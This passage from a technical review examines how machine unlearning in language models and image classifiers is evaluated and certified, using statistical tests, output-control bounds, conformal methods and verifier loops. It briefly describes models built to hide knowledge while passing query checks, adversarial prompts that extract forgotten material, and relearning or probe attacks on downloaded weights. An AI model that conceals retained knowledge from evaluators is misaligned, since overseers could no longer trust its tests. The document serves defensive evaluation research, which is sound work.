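Extraction strength did best overall. Membership inference separated the two groups of models well, but rounding the weights easily distorted its results, and Dorna and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness, but this doesn't validate TOFU's forget quality, because the check covered the truth ratio as a measure of knowledge and didn't include the forget quality p-value among its 12 metrics.

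Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of three scores, in which one very low score pulls the total down sharply. They also scored the original and retrained models:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO, the best method overall | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
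| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can partly predict the answers from their style and from what it learned about other authors. GradDiff scores 0.97 for forgetting but almost zero for privacy, because it behaves very differently from the retrained model on the forget set. SimNPO ranks first partly because its level of forgetting is about the same as the retrained model's.

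A method could still beat the retrained model in this ranking. Scores of 0.60 for forgetting, 0.90 for privacy and 0.99 for utility would give 0.79 overall, but that model would be further from the retrained one than a model that scored 0.31 for forgetting. Dorna and colleagues found that a different ranking procedure can give a very different order. Their privacy scores also require a retrained model or a perfectly matched held-out set, which few developers have. They therefore tuned each method using only the forgetting and utility scores.

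### New phrasings of invented facts

If a metric's questions use the same wording that the developer used during unlearning, the model may have learned only to avoid that wording. Yang and Yeung (2026) tested this in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, using invented facts and a closely matched retrained model.

Yang and Yeung used nine open language models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on four facts to forget and four to keep, each phrased three ways and mixed with Wikipedia text. They trained a reference model the same way but left out the four facts to forget. They ran this with five random seeds per model, which gave 45 combinations, and applied several unlearning methods at various settings to produce 820 candidate models.

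The task is harder because the model must keep four facts. Otherwise, a developer could go back to the model from before the training. Doing so here also removes those four facts, and the loss on them is 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 in the reference.

Yang and Yeung first compared candidates with the reference in a common way, by the KL divergence between their predictions on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. They then tested the candidates on held-out probes, which were paraphrases that neither training nor unlearning had used. These probes showed that candidates that passed the first comparison had still retained the forget facts. Their loss on those facts was on average 2.82 nats (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16) below the level for facts a model had never learned. A lower loss means that the model assigns the right answer a higher probability, and 2.82 nats corresponds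 to a factor of about 17.

Methods that train on particular phrasings were the most prone to this. Yang and Yeung's later test for remaining knowledge rejected 77% to 87% of these methods' candidates. Methods that change the weights more directly removed the forget facts across phrasings but damaged the retained ones. Results on familiar wording can be misleading. On trained phrasings, KL reversion, which trains the model back towards its original predictions on the forget facts, came about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent did. However, none of its candidates met the final criteria, because knowledge of the facts remained when they were phrased in new ways.

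### Retrained models also differ from one another

To judge whether a gap matters, a developer needs to know how much two retrained models differ. Yang and Yeung chose one combination from each of the five families and built its reference model three times. They compared the models' losses on individual facts in new phrasings and took the 90th percentile of the differences. Across the five families, this percentile ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, with a median of 0.93.

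If an unlearned model differs from its reference by 0.5 nats on one fact, the developer can't conclude much, because a second retrained model might differ from the reference by as much. The average of 2.82 nats is about three times the median variation but slightly below the figure for the Qwen2.5 family, which varied most. Three retrainings per family are also too few to estimate a 90th percentile well.

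A fixed pass mark can fail for a related reason. Yang and Yeung had proposed a certificate with three conditions:

1. The candidate passes a test for remaining knowledge of the forget facts.
2. Its loss on the retained facts is at most 0.5 nats.
3. After learning the forget facts again, it returns to within 0.5 nats of the original model, measured by KL divergence on the retained facts and Wikipedia text.

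The third condition, called the round trip, tests for lasting side effects of unlearning. A model that has lost only the forget facts should become much like the original once it relearns them.

Only three of the 820 candidates met all three conditions, but the retrained reference met them in only 1 of 45 combinations, usually meeting the first and failing the other two. The original model, which had learned the retained facts and never unlearned anything, met the second condition in only 4 of 45. The small models didn't learn the facts well enough to reach a loss of 0.5. Relearning also changed these models by more than 0.5 nats in 31 of 45 cases, even when they started with the forget facts still in place.

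Yang and Yeung then measured the candidates relative to the original and reference models, using the variation between retrainings as the tolerance. This time 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. Twenty-nine of them came from the Qwen2.5 family, which had the widest tolerance. Only four passed when the tightest tolerance, 0.82 nats, was applied to every family. In the 15 combinations, the candidates selected by their method averaged 0.80 nats from the reference on new phrasings of the forget facts, compared with 5.17 nats for those chosen using the trained phrasings. Yang and Yeung admit that this comparison favours their method, because the method selects candidates partly by the same measurement.

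### How many facts a rank test needs

The test for remaining knowledge compares the four forget facts with other invented facts that no model has learned. For each fact, the evaluator takes the candidate's loss and subtracts the loss of the model before any of this training, then ranks the differences. If the candidate still retains the forget facts, their differences should cluster at the low end.

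With four forget facts and four never-learned ones, there are 70 ways to assign four of the eight ranks to the forget facts. Even if the forget facts take the four lowest ranks, the clearest possible evidence of knowledge, the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

This would be low enough for one candidate, but each combination has up to 20. With that many tests, some good candidates would fail by chance at the 5% level, so Yang and Yeung use Holm's correction. It rejects nobody unless the lowest p-value is at most 0.05/20, or 1/400. A p-value of 1/70 can never meet this requirement, however much the candidates know. In general, for m forget facts, n never-learned facts and K candidates, a test at level α can reject a candidate only if

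(m + n)! / (m! · n!) ≥ K/α.

With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 arrangements, well above the bound of 400. The number of rejected candidates rose from 0 to 498 of 820. Adding never-learned facts requires only extra queries, because no model has to train on them. Meeting the bound makes rejection possible, but with only four forget facts the test may still miss modest amounts of remaining knowledge.

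Yang and Yeung measured the difference between passing a test and being equivalent by applying an equivalence test to the 322 surviving candidates. This test assumes that the gap between a candidate and a model that had never learned the facts is large unless the evidence shows it is small. With a tolerance of 0.93 nats, only 28% of the candidates were equivalent to such a model. The median gap was 1.93 nats, about twice the tolerance.

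Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model can't show whether unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution over models. If a developer compares one unlearned model with R retrained ones, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/(R + 1), so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 retrained models, and TOFU uses one. Even the 512 pairs in the NeurIPS challenge were too few to check an (ε,δ)-unlearning claim with δ = 10⁻⁵, because an event that rare would almost certainly not occur among them.

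### Choosing a model without a retrained one

Benchmarks include a retrained model, but a developer with a real deletion request normally has none. Yang and Yeung therefore ask when a developer could choose a good candidate without one. X denotes what the developer can measure: each candidate's loss on the forget facts, its round-trip result, and the original model's losses on never-learned facts. τ denotes the retrained model's loss on the forget facts. A candidate is adequate if it is close enough to the retrained model and its loss on the forget facts is at least τ.

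Their identifiability theorem states that, under two assumptions, a rule that always picks an adequate candidate from X exists if and only if X determines τ. The argument has two halves:

1. If X determines τ, the developer can discard every candidate whose loss is below τ and choose the one with the best round-trip result. The first assumption is that this candidate is close enough to the retrained model.
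2. If X doesn't determine τ, there are two situations with the same X but different values of τ. The rule must choose the same candidate in both. The second assumption is that no candidate is adequate in both, so the rule fails at least once.

Much of the conclusion depends on these assumptions. In practice, if the retrained models in the two situations were similar enough, one candidate could be adequate for both, and the second half wouldn't apply.

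The bridge example shows why τ can be unknown. After the newspaper's ten articles are removed, 40 other documents still give the opening year, so a retrained model may assign that year a fairly high probability, while a model trained on no text about the bridge would not. The developer can't use losses on facts about imaginary bridges to determine which of these levels to aim for, because the right level depends on what the remaining documents contain.

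TOFU has the same problem, since a model can partly infer the answers from their style. Yang and Yeung measured losses of about 0.5 to 2 nats for the retrained model on forget questions, but about 8 nats on similar questions that no model had learned. Their test compares candidates with the higher loss, so it rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. The test had plenty of questions this time, 40 of each kind, but it compared the candidates with the wrong target.

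A developer can at least detect this problem. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence for each fact into the prompt of the model from before training, then measured the probability the model assigned to the fact. If the evidence makes the fact likely, a retrained model could probably infer it too. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the retrained and original models. To use this method, the developer must find the relevant evidence, which in a web corpus could mean finding all 40 documents.

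Even with the right target, a test that only queries the model has limits. Yang and Yeung built models to hide knowledge, and some of these models passed all of the query-based checks. They outline the same argument that applies to any fixed list of test prompts, which is that a model can match the reference on every query and still retain the knowledge elsewhere. The argument covers tests that use only a model's responses, without a retrained reference, and that place no restriction on how the developer made the model. Yang and Yeung leave open whether a verifier could do better with access to the weights, knowledge of the training process, or queries chosen at random or in response to earlier answers.

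## Bounds on how often a model gives unwanted outputs

An output criterion limits how often a model gives unwanted answers, whatever a retrained model would have done, so a developer can promise to meet one without having a retrained model for comparison. Alkhatib and colleagues want criteria like this to define unlearning. Their examples are a system that reveals a given user's private information at most 1% of the time, or produces harmful or infringing content at most 5% of the time.

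### The (α,β) definition

Their definition starts from a grading function g, which scores the model's output against a reference answer and gives higher scores to better outputs. The developer sets a pass mark λ, and an output is admissible if it scores at least λ. For 0 ≤ α ≤ β ≤ 1, an unlearning method achieves (α,β)-output control if

Pr(admissible output, for an example from p_r) ≥ 1 − α, and

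Pr(inadmissible output, for an example from p_f) ≥ β.

Suppose g measures whether an answer is correct. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of retain questions correctly and at most 1% of forget questions. The gap between α and β matters because if both are 0.05, a model that answers 95% of both kinds of question correctly passes without having forgotten anything.

The total variation distance between the two populations also limits how selectively any model can forget. Both inequalities can hold only if β − α ≤ TV(p_r, p_f). The examiner's two half-overlapping tests have a distance of 0.5, so no method can reach a β above 0.55 at α = 0.05.

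Both inequalities have to use the same grader, which causes a problem for some of the graders that Alkhatib and colleagues suggest, such as those that score how toxic an output is or how much private information it leaks. Higher scores mean better outputs, so the second inequality, read literally, would require the model to leak on at least β of the forget questions. A developer who wants to limit leaks has to reverse that inequality or use a separate grader for forget questions.

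The developer can meet the definition by any method, such as changing the weights, adding a module or filtering the outputs, and a model that already meets both limits needs no change. Anyone with fresh labelled questions from both populations can check the claim, so forging training logs doesn't help a dishonest developer.

### Certifying the limits from a sample

To certify the limits, Alkhatib and colleagues point to learn-then-test, a general method for choosing a system's settings with a statistical guarantee. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, spell out the steps for one setting of their own system. Applied to a limit of 5% on leaks, the steps are:

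1. The developer lists k candidate settings in advance, for example 20 strengths of an unlearning method.
2. The developer runs each candidate on m calibration questions from p_f and records its observed leak rate r.
3. For each candidate with r below 5%, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true leak rate is above 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of e^(−2m(0.05 − r)²).
4. The developer keeps the candidates whose p-value is below 0.05/k.

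With 95% confidence, every candidate that survives has a true leak rate of at most 5%, and the developer can pick whichever does best on retain questions. For k = 20 and m = 2,000, a candidate survives if it leaks at most 22 times (1.1%). An exact binomial test is less conservative and would allow about 70 leaks.

Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest choosing λ so that the model meets the target levels. This needs care because λ determines what counts as a leak, so a developer who adjusts it until the model passes changes the guarantee without changing the model.

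Conformal prediction uses a calibration sample to make a classifier return a set of labels for each input instead of a single label. Each label's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. With 999 calibration examples and an allowed error rate of α = 0.05, the developer scores the right label for each example and takes the 950th smallest score as the cutoff. The set for a new input contains every label that scores at or below this cutoff. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the set contains the right label at least 95% of the time.

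*Conformal Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, 2025) defined unlearning through these sets, and the (α,β) definition generalises that definition. The set must contain the right label for at least a fraction 1 − α of retain examples and exclude it for at least a fraction β of forget examples.

Their version has a further limit when the calibration sample includes forget data. The sets miss at most a share α of all examples, and misses on forget data make up π_f·β of all examples, where π_f is the share of forget data, so π_f·β can't exceed α. If forget data make up 20% of the examples and α is 0.05, β can be at most 0.25. A higher β requires rarer forget data, a larger α, or a calibration sample drawn only from retain data.

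*Conformal Unlearning* applies to groups of examples with something in common, such as a class, a user or a cluster of similar images. For single or randomly chosen examples, it recommends the usual approach of approximating a retrained model. A newspaper that wants ten particular articles deleted would therefore have to describe a wider group that the articles represent.

### Evidence against using weights or retraining as the standard

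Besides the CommonCanvas images, Alkhatib and colleagues offer experiments on image classifiers. The sign flips that moved a model's weights by at most 2% also changed its predicted label on 24% to 99% of test images, depending on the network. In a second test, they added Gaussian noise to every weight:

| Network | Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
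| ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 81.20% | 31.68% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.002 | 76.96% | 0.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 81.48% | 41.20% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | 82.74% | 40.70% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.02 | 77.80% | 19.68% |

A small change to a model's weights can cause a much larger change in its output. For example, if a model with two weights outputs a·b·x, with a = 1,000 and b = 1, raising b by 0.01 moves the output at x = 1 from 1,000 to 1,010. A large network has many layers that can magnify a change in this way.

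These results are a good reason not to judge unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights, but they don't test (ε,δ)-unlearning, which also covers behaviour. *Conformal Unlearning* compares a certified method with retraining, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The certified model scored 31.08% on forgotten images and 67.96% on retained ones, against 34.79% and 71.25% for the retrained model. Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay treat these gaps as a weakness of the certificate, but a difference of three or four percentage points between two individual models is weak evidence for that.

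The argument against retraining rests on a different ImageNet experiment. The original model classified 84.06% of the forget set correctly, and a model retrained without that set classified only 33.07% correctly. With conformal sets at α = 0.05, however, the share of forget examples whose set missed the right label rose only from 6% to 8%, so the retrained model's sets still contained the right label about 92% of the time. *Conformal Unlearning* calls this "fake conformal unlearning".

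The name overstates this result. The conformal guarantee holds for any model, because a less accurate model gets larger sets. If the calibration sample contains forget data, the cutoff partly adapts to them. Coverage can therefore stay high while accuracy falls, and the loss appears in the size of the sets rather than in coverage. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, the sets contained about 20 of the 100 labels on average. A set of 20 labels that includes the right one gives some information, but far less than a single correct label.

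*Conformal Unlearning* partly addresses this with a refined definition that counts only small sets of labels. In a task with 20 document classes, for instance, the developer might ignore sets of more than five labels for forgotten documents and sets of more than seven for retained ones.

### Sampling many answers to the same prompt

A language model has no natural list of labels, so the developer samples answers and counts leaks. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the leak rate. Otherwise, the developer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the largest leak rate that would produce the observed number of leaks or fewer at least 5% of the time. For ten leaks in 1,000 independent prompts, this 95% upper bound is about 1.7%.

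*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applied this bound to repeated answers to one prompt. Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. But deployed systems usually sample, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

Researchers tested a Llama 2 model whose makers had tried to erase its knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. With greedy decoding, the knowledge appeared to be gone. When they sampled answers instead, the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

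The leak rate can be below 10% even when the bound is above 10%, because a small sample alone can push the bound that high. For example, 28 answers with no leaks give a bound of just over 10%. The keyword rule also misses paraphrases and may flag answers that mention the keyword by chance. But sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed, so a greedy test can't establish forgetting.

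Some leaks are partial. Scholten and colleagues therefore also allow a leakage score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between an answer and the right one. If the developer samples n answers, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the next answer scores above x is at most

(share of sampled answers above x) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This bound holds for every x at once, but it is looser than a bound for a single x chosen in advance. With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the second term is 3.8 percentage points, even if no answer scored above x. If a developer fixes one definition of a leak in advance and none of the 1,024 answers meets it, the bound is 0.29%.

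Each bound covers one question. For 100 bounds to all hold with 95% confidence, the developer needs 99.95% confidence in each. With 1,000 clean answers per question, this raises each bound from 0.30% to 0.76%. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers fixed prompts and can't assess a model's answers to every possible input.

They also propose reducing leaks from sampling. Extra training makes the model's answers to questions about the material it should forget less varied, and the system switches to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence passes a threshold. Testing with greedy decoding then gives a better picture of what users will see, but it still gives no information about questions the developer didn't ask.

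### Retrying until a verifier accepts

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave the weights alone and control each answer before the user sees it:

1. The system asks the language model to answer the question without revealing anything about the person or topic to be forgotten.
2. A second language model, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 10 and gives its reasons. Higher scores mean that less has leaked.
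3. If the score is at least 9, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the first model tries again, with its earlier answers and the verifier's reasons in the prompt.
4. After T attempts, the system gives up and returns the answer with the highest score so far.

The developer sets T using conformal prediction. They run the loop on each of m calibration prompts until the verifier accepts an answer, then record the number of attempts. With 99 prompts and α = 0.1, T is the 90th smallest count. A new prompt from the same source then gets an accepted answer within T attempts at least 90% of the time.

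The tests used two Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, on questions about famous people and on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that someone could misuse. Across 14 combinations of model and question set, T ranged from 13 to 100, and the loop's average number of attempts ranged from 3 to 20. The share of acceptable answers ranged from 80.7% to 96.4% and was below the 90% target in seven combinations.

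Results below the target don't contradict the theorem, because its 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. Across samples of 40 prompts, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, which falls to about 0.9 with 1,000 prompts. Learn-then-test chooses a larger T, so that the rate reaches the target with high probability for the sample the developer actually has.

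The guarantee concerns what the verifier accepts, and the verifier can be wrong. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that if it misjudges a share ε of the returned answers, independently of their content, at least (1 − α)(1 − ε) of them are truly acceptable. With α = ε = 0.1, that is 81%. In a simulation that flipped verdicts at random, the measured share of acceptable answers stayed above this bound.

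In practice, errors may be more common among returned answers than among all attempts, because the loop keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Suppose only 5% of attempts at a hard prompt are acceptable, and the verifier accepts all of those and 10% of the rest. About two-thirds of the accepted answers (0.095 out of 0.145) are then unacceptable, although the verifier misjudges fewer than one attempt in ten. The ε in the theorem refers to returned answers, so a developer has to measure it on those and not on a random sample of attempts.

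One published example shows how much the result depends on the grader. A Gemma model that was supposed to reveal nothing about J.K. Rowling was asked when the first Harry Potter book came out. Its first answer gave the exact date. Its 21st and final answer placed the book in the latter half of the 1990s, which correctly narrows the date to five years, since the book came out in 1997.

In the experiments, the verifier's instructions also included the correct answer to each question, as the information to avoid. A deployed system would often lack this advantage, because a developer can't supply the answer to every question a user might think of. The same model scored the final answers in the main tests, so the high scores partly reflect how well the loop satisfies that particular verifier.

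A fixed refusal would do even better by this measure. The verifier is instructed to give a refusal 10 points, so a system that refused after T failed attempts would pass almost every time, and T would no longer need calibration. Alkhatib and colleagues object to fixed replies because such replies let an outsider see which inputs belong to the forgotten group.

### The bound depends on who is asking

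All these guarantees are averages over some distribution of prompts. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 ordinary prompts, finds ten leaks and reports an upper bound of 1.7%. In actual use, 5% of prompts are adversarial, written to extract the forgotten material, and leak half the time. The other 95% leak 1% of the time. The true rate is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345,

or about 3.5%, twice the reported bound. The developer made no statistical mistake. The bound is correct for ordinary prompts, but the sample contained no others. An attacker who sends only adversarial prompts gets a leak half the time.

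If the developer knows that at most 5% of prompts are adversarial, they can still give a cautious bound on the overall rate. Even if every adversarial prompt causes a leak, the rate is at most 0.95 × 1.7% + 5%, or about 6.6%. Most of this bound comes from the 5% adversarial share, which testing more ordinary prompts cannot reduce.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey of the field, propose that every unlearning claim should declare a target event, which has three parts. For the bridge whose opening year a model should forget, they might look like this:

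- The query scope consists of a basic distribution of questions, such as "When did the bridge open?", and a list of transformations under which the model must still not reveal the year. These could include paraphrases, translations and indirect questions about the bridge's age.
- The preservation scope covers what must stay the same. It includes ordinary questions and, separately, questions close to the target, such as which river the bridge crosses.
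- The presence criterion scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the target it contains. The exact year might score 1 and "the early 1930s" 0.5.

The survey then defines the average target risk as the expected score on the basic questions, and the robust target risk as the highest expected score under any declared transformation. A method should keep the robust risk below a limit while changing the model's other answers as little as possible and using a reasonable amount of resources.

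Declaring the scope makes the claim testable. Suppose the developer declares ten transformations, counts any non-zero score as a leak, and finds no leaks in 3,000 independent answers sampled under each transformation. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most about 0.18% under every one of the ten. The preservation requirement compares the unlearned model with the original. For a language model, the developer can compute probabilities under both, so the comparison doesn't require p_r(x), which nobody knows.

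The robust risk is still an average within each transformation, so it can be low even if one paraphrase among thousands always elicits the unwanted output. The declared list of transformations may also omit the one an attacker will use. Feng and colleagues list where a target's boundary lies as one of the field's open problems.

### Objections and replies

Data-protection law mainly regulates the use of personal data, so output guarantees alone may not satisfy it. Alkhatib and colleagues reply that people want unlearning for many reasons besides compliance, and that separate work on the weights should deal with where a model's knowledge came from. Output control alone therefore doesn't help anyone who objects to the use of their data.

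Critics also point out that someone has to choose the grading function in advance, while a comparison with a retrained model seems to need no such choice. Alkhatib and colleagues answer that the comparison only hides the question of which harm matters, while an explicit grader makes it visible. This reply is good when the harm is easy to state, such as printing a particular phone number, but less convincing when nobody agrees what counts as the forgotten content. For example, a grader that passes "the early 1930s" and one that rejects it can give very different leak rates for the same model.

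Another objection is that prompts change after calibration, especially when people deliberately probe for forgotten material. Alkhatib and colleagues accept this limitation but consider it manageable, because some versions of conformal prediction are designed for data whose distribution shifts. These methods need some information about the shift, such as how much more common certain prompts have become or how far apart the two distributions are. They are better suited to gradual changes in what users ask than to an attacker who searches for prompts that draw out the forgotten material.

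Another objection is that a model can stop giving an answer but still contain the information. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that identical outputs can come from different internal representations, the numbers that a network computes before its final layer. For example, a final layer might receive three numbers and ignore the third. If the third number is 5 higher for every forgotten image, the predictions don't change, but anyone who can read that number can pick out the forgotten images.

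They then looked for such traces in image classifiers that were supposed to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In one test, they replaced each network's last layer and trained only the new layer on all ten classes. This linear probe shows how easily the internal representation separates the forgotten class from the others. In another test, they fine-tuned the model on five forgotten images and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on the class.

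| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy with a new last layer | Passes to relearn the class (successful runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | Not reached (0 of 3) |

All five models appear to have forgotten the class. With a new last layer, three of the unlearned models recognise at least 70% of its images, and a fourth method, POUR-P, reaches 83.4%. The retrained model's 45.1% is the right baseline, because features learned from the other nine classes also help to recognise the tenth, and the new layer is trained on images from the forgotten class.

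The two tests don't always give the same result. SCRUB scores almost the same as retraining on the probe, but it relearned the class about ten times as fast, losing all its accuracy on the other classes in the process. Amnesiac never relearned the class, although its representation still separates that class well. SSD gives the clearest evidence of a practical risk, because it relearned the class sooner than the retrained models and remained about 80% accurate on the other classes.

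Yong and colleagues studied classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to language models, but the proof applies wherever a final layer's output doesn't depend on part of its input. How much this matters depends on what access people have to the model. A user who can only send prompts can't replace a layer, but someone who downloads the weights can, and a service that lets customers fine-tune its models may allow relearning. Alkhatib and colleagues leave this threat to research on protecting the weights, which they regard as a necessary complement to output control. (ε,δ)-unlearning covers this threat, because the properties it compares include what a probe can read from a model's internal representations. The verifier loop doesn't protect against someone with the weights, because it doesn't change them.
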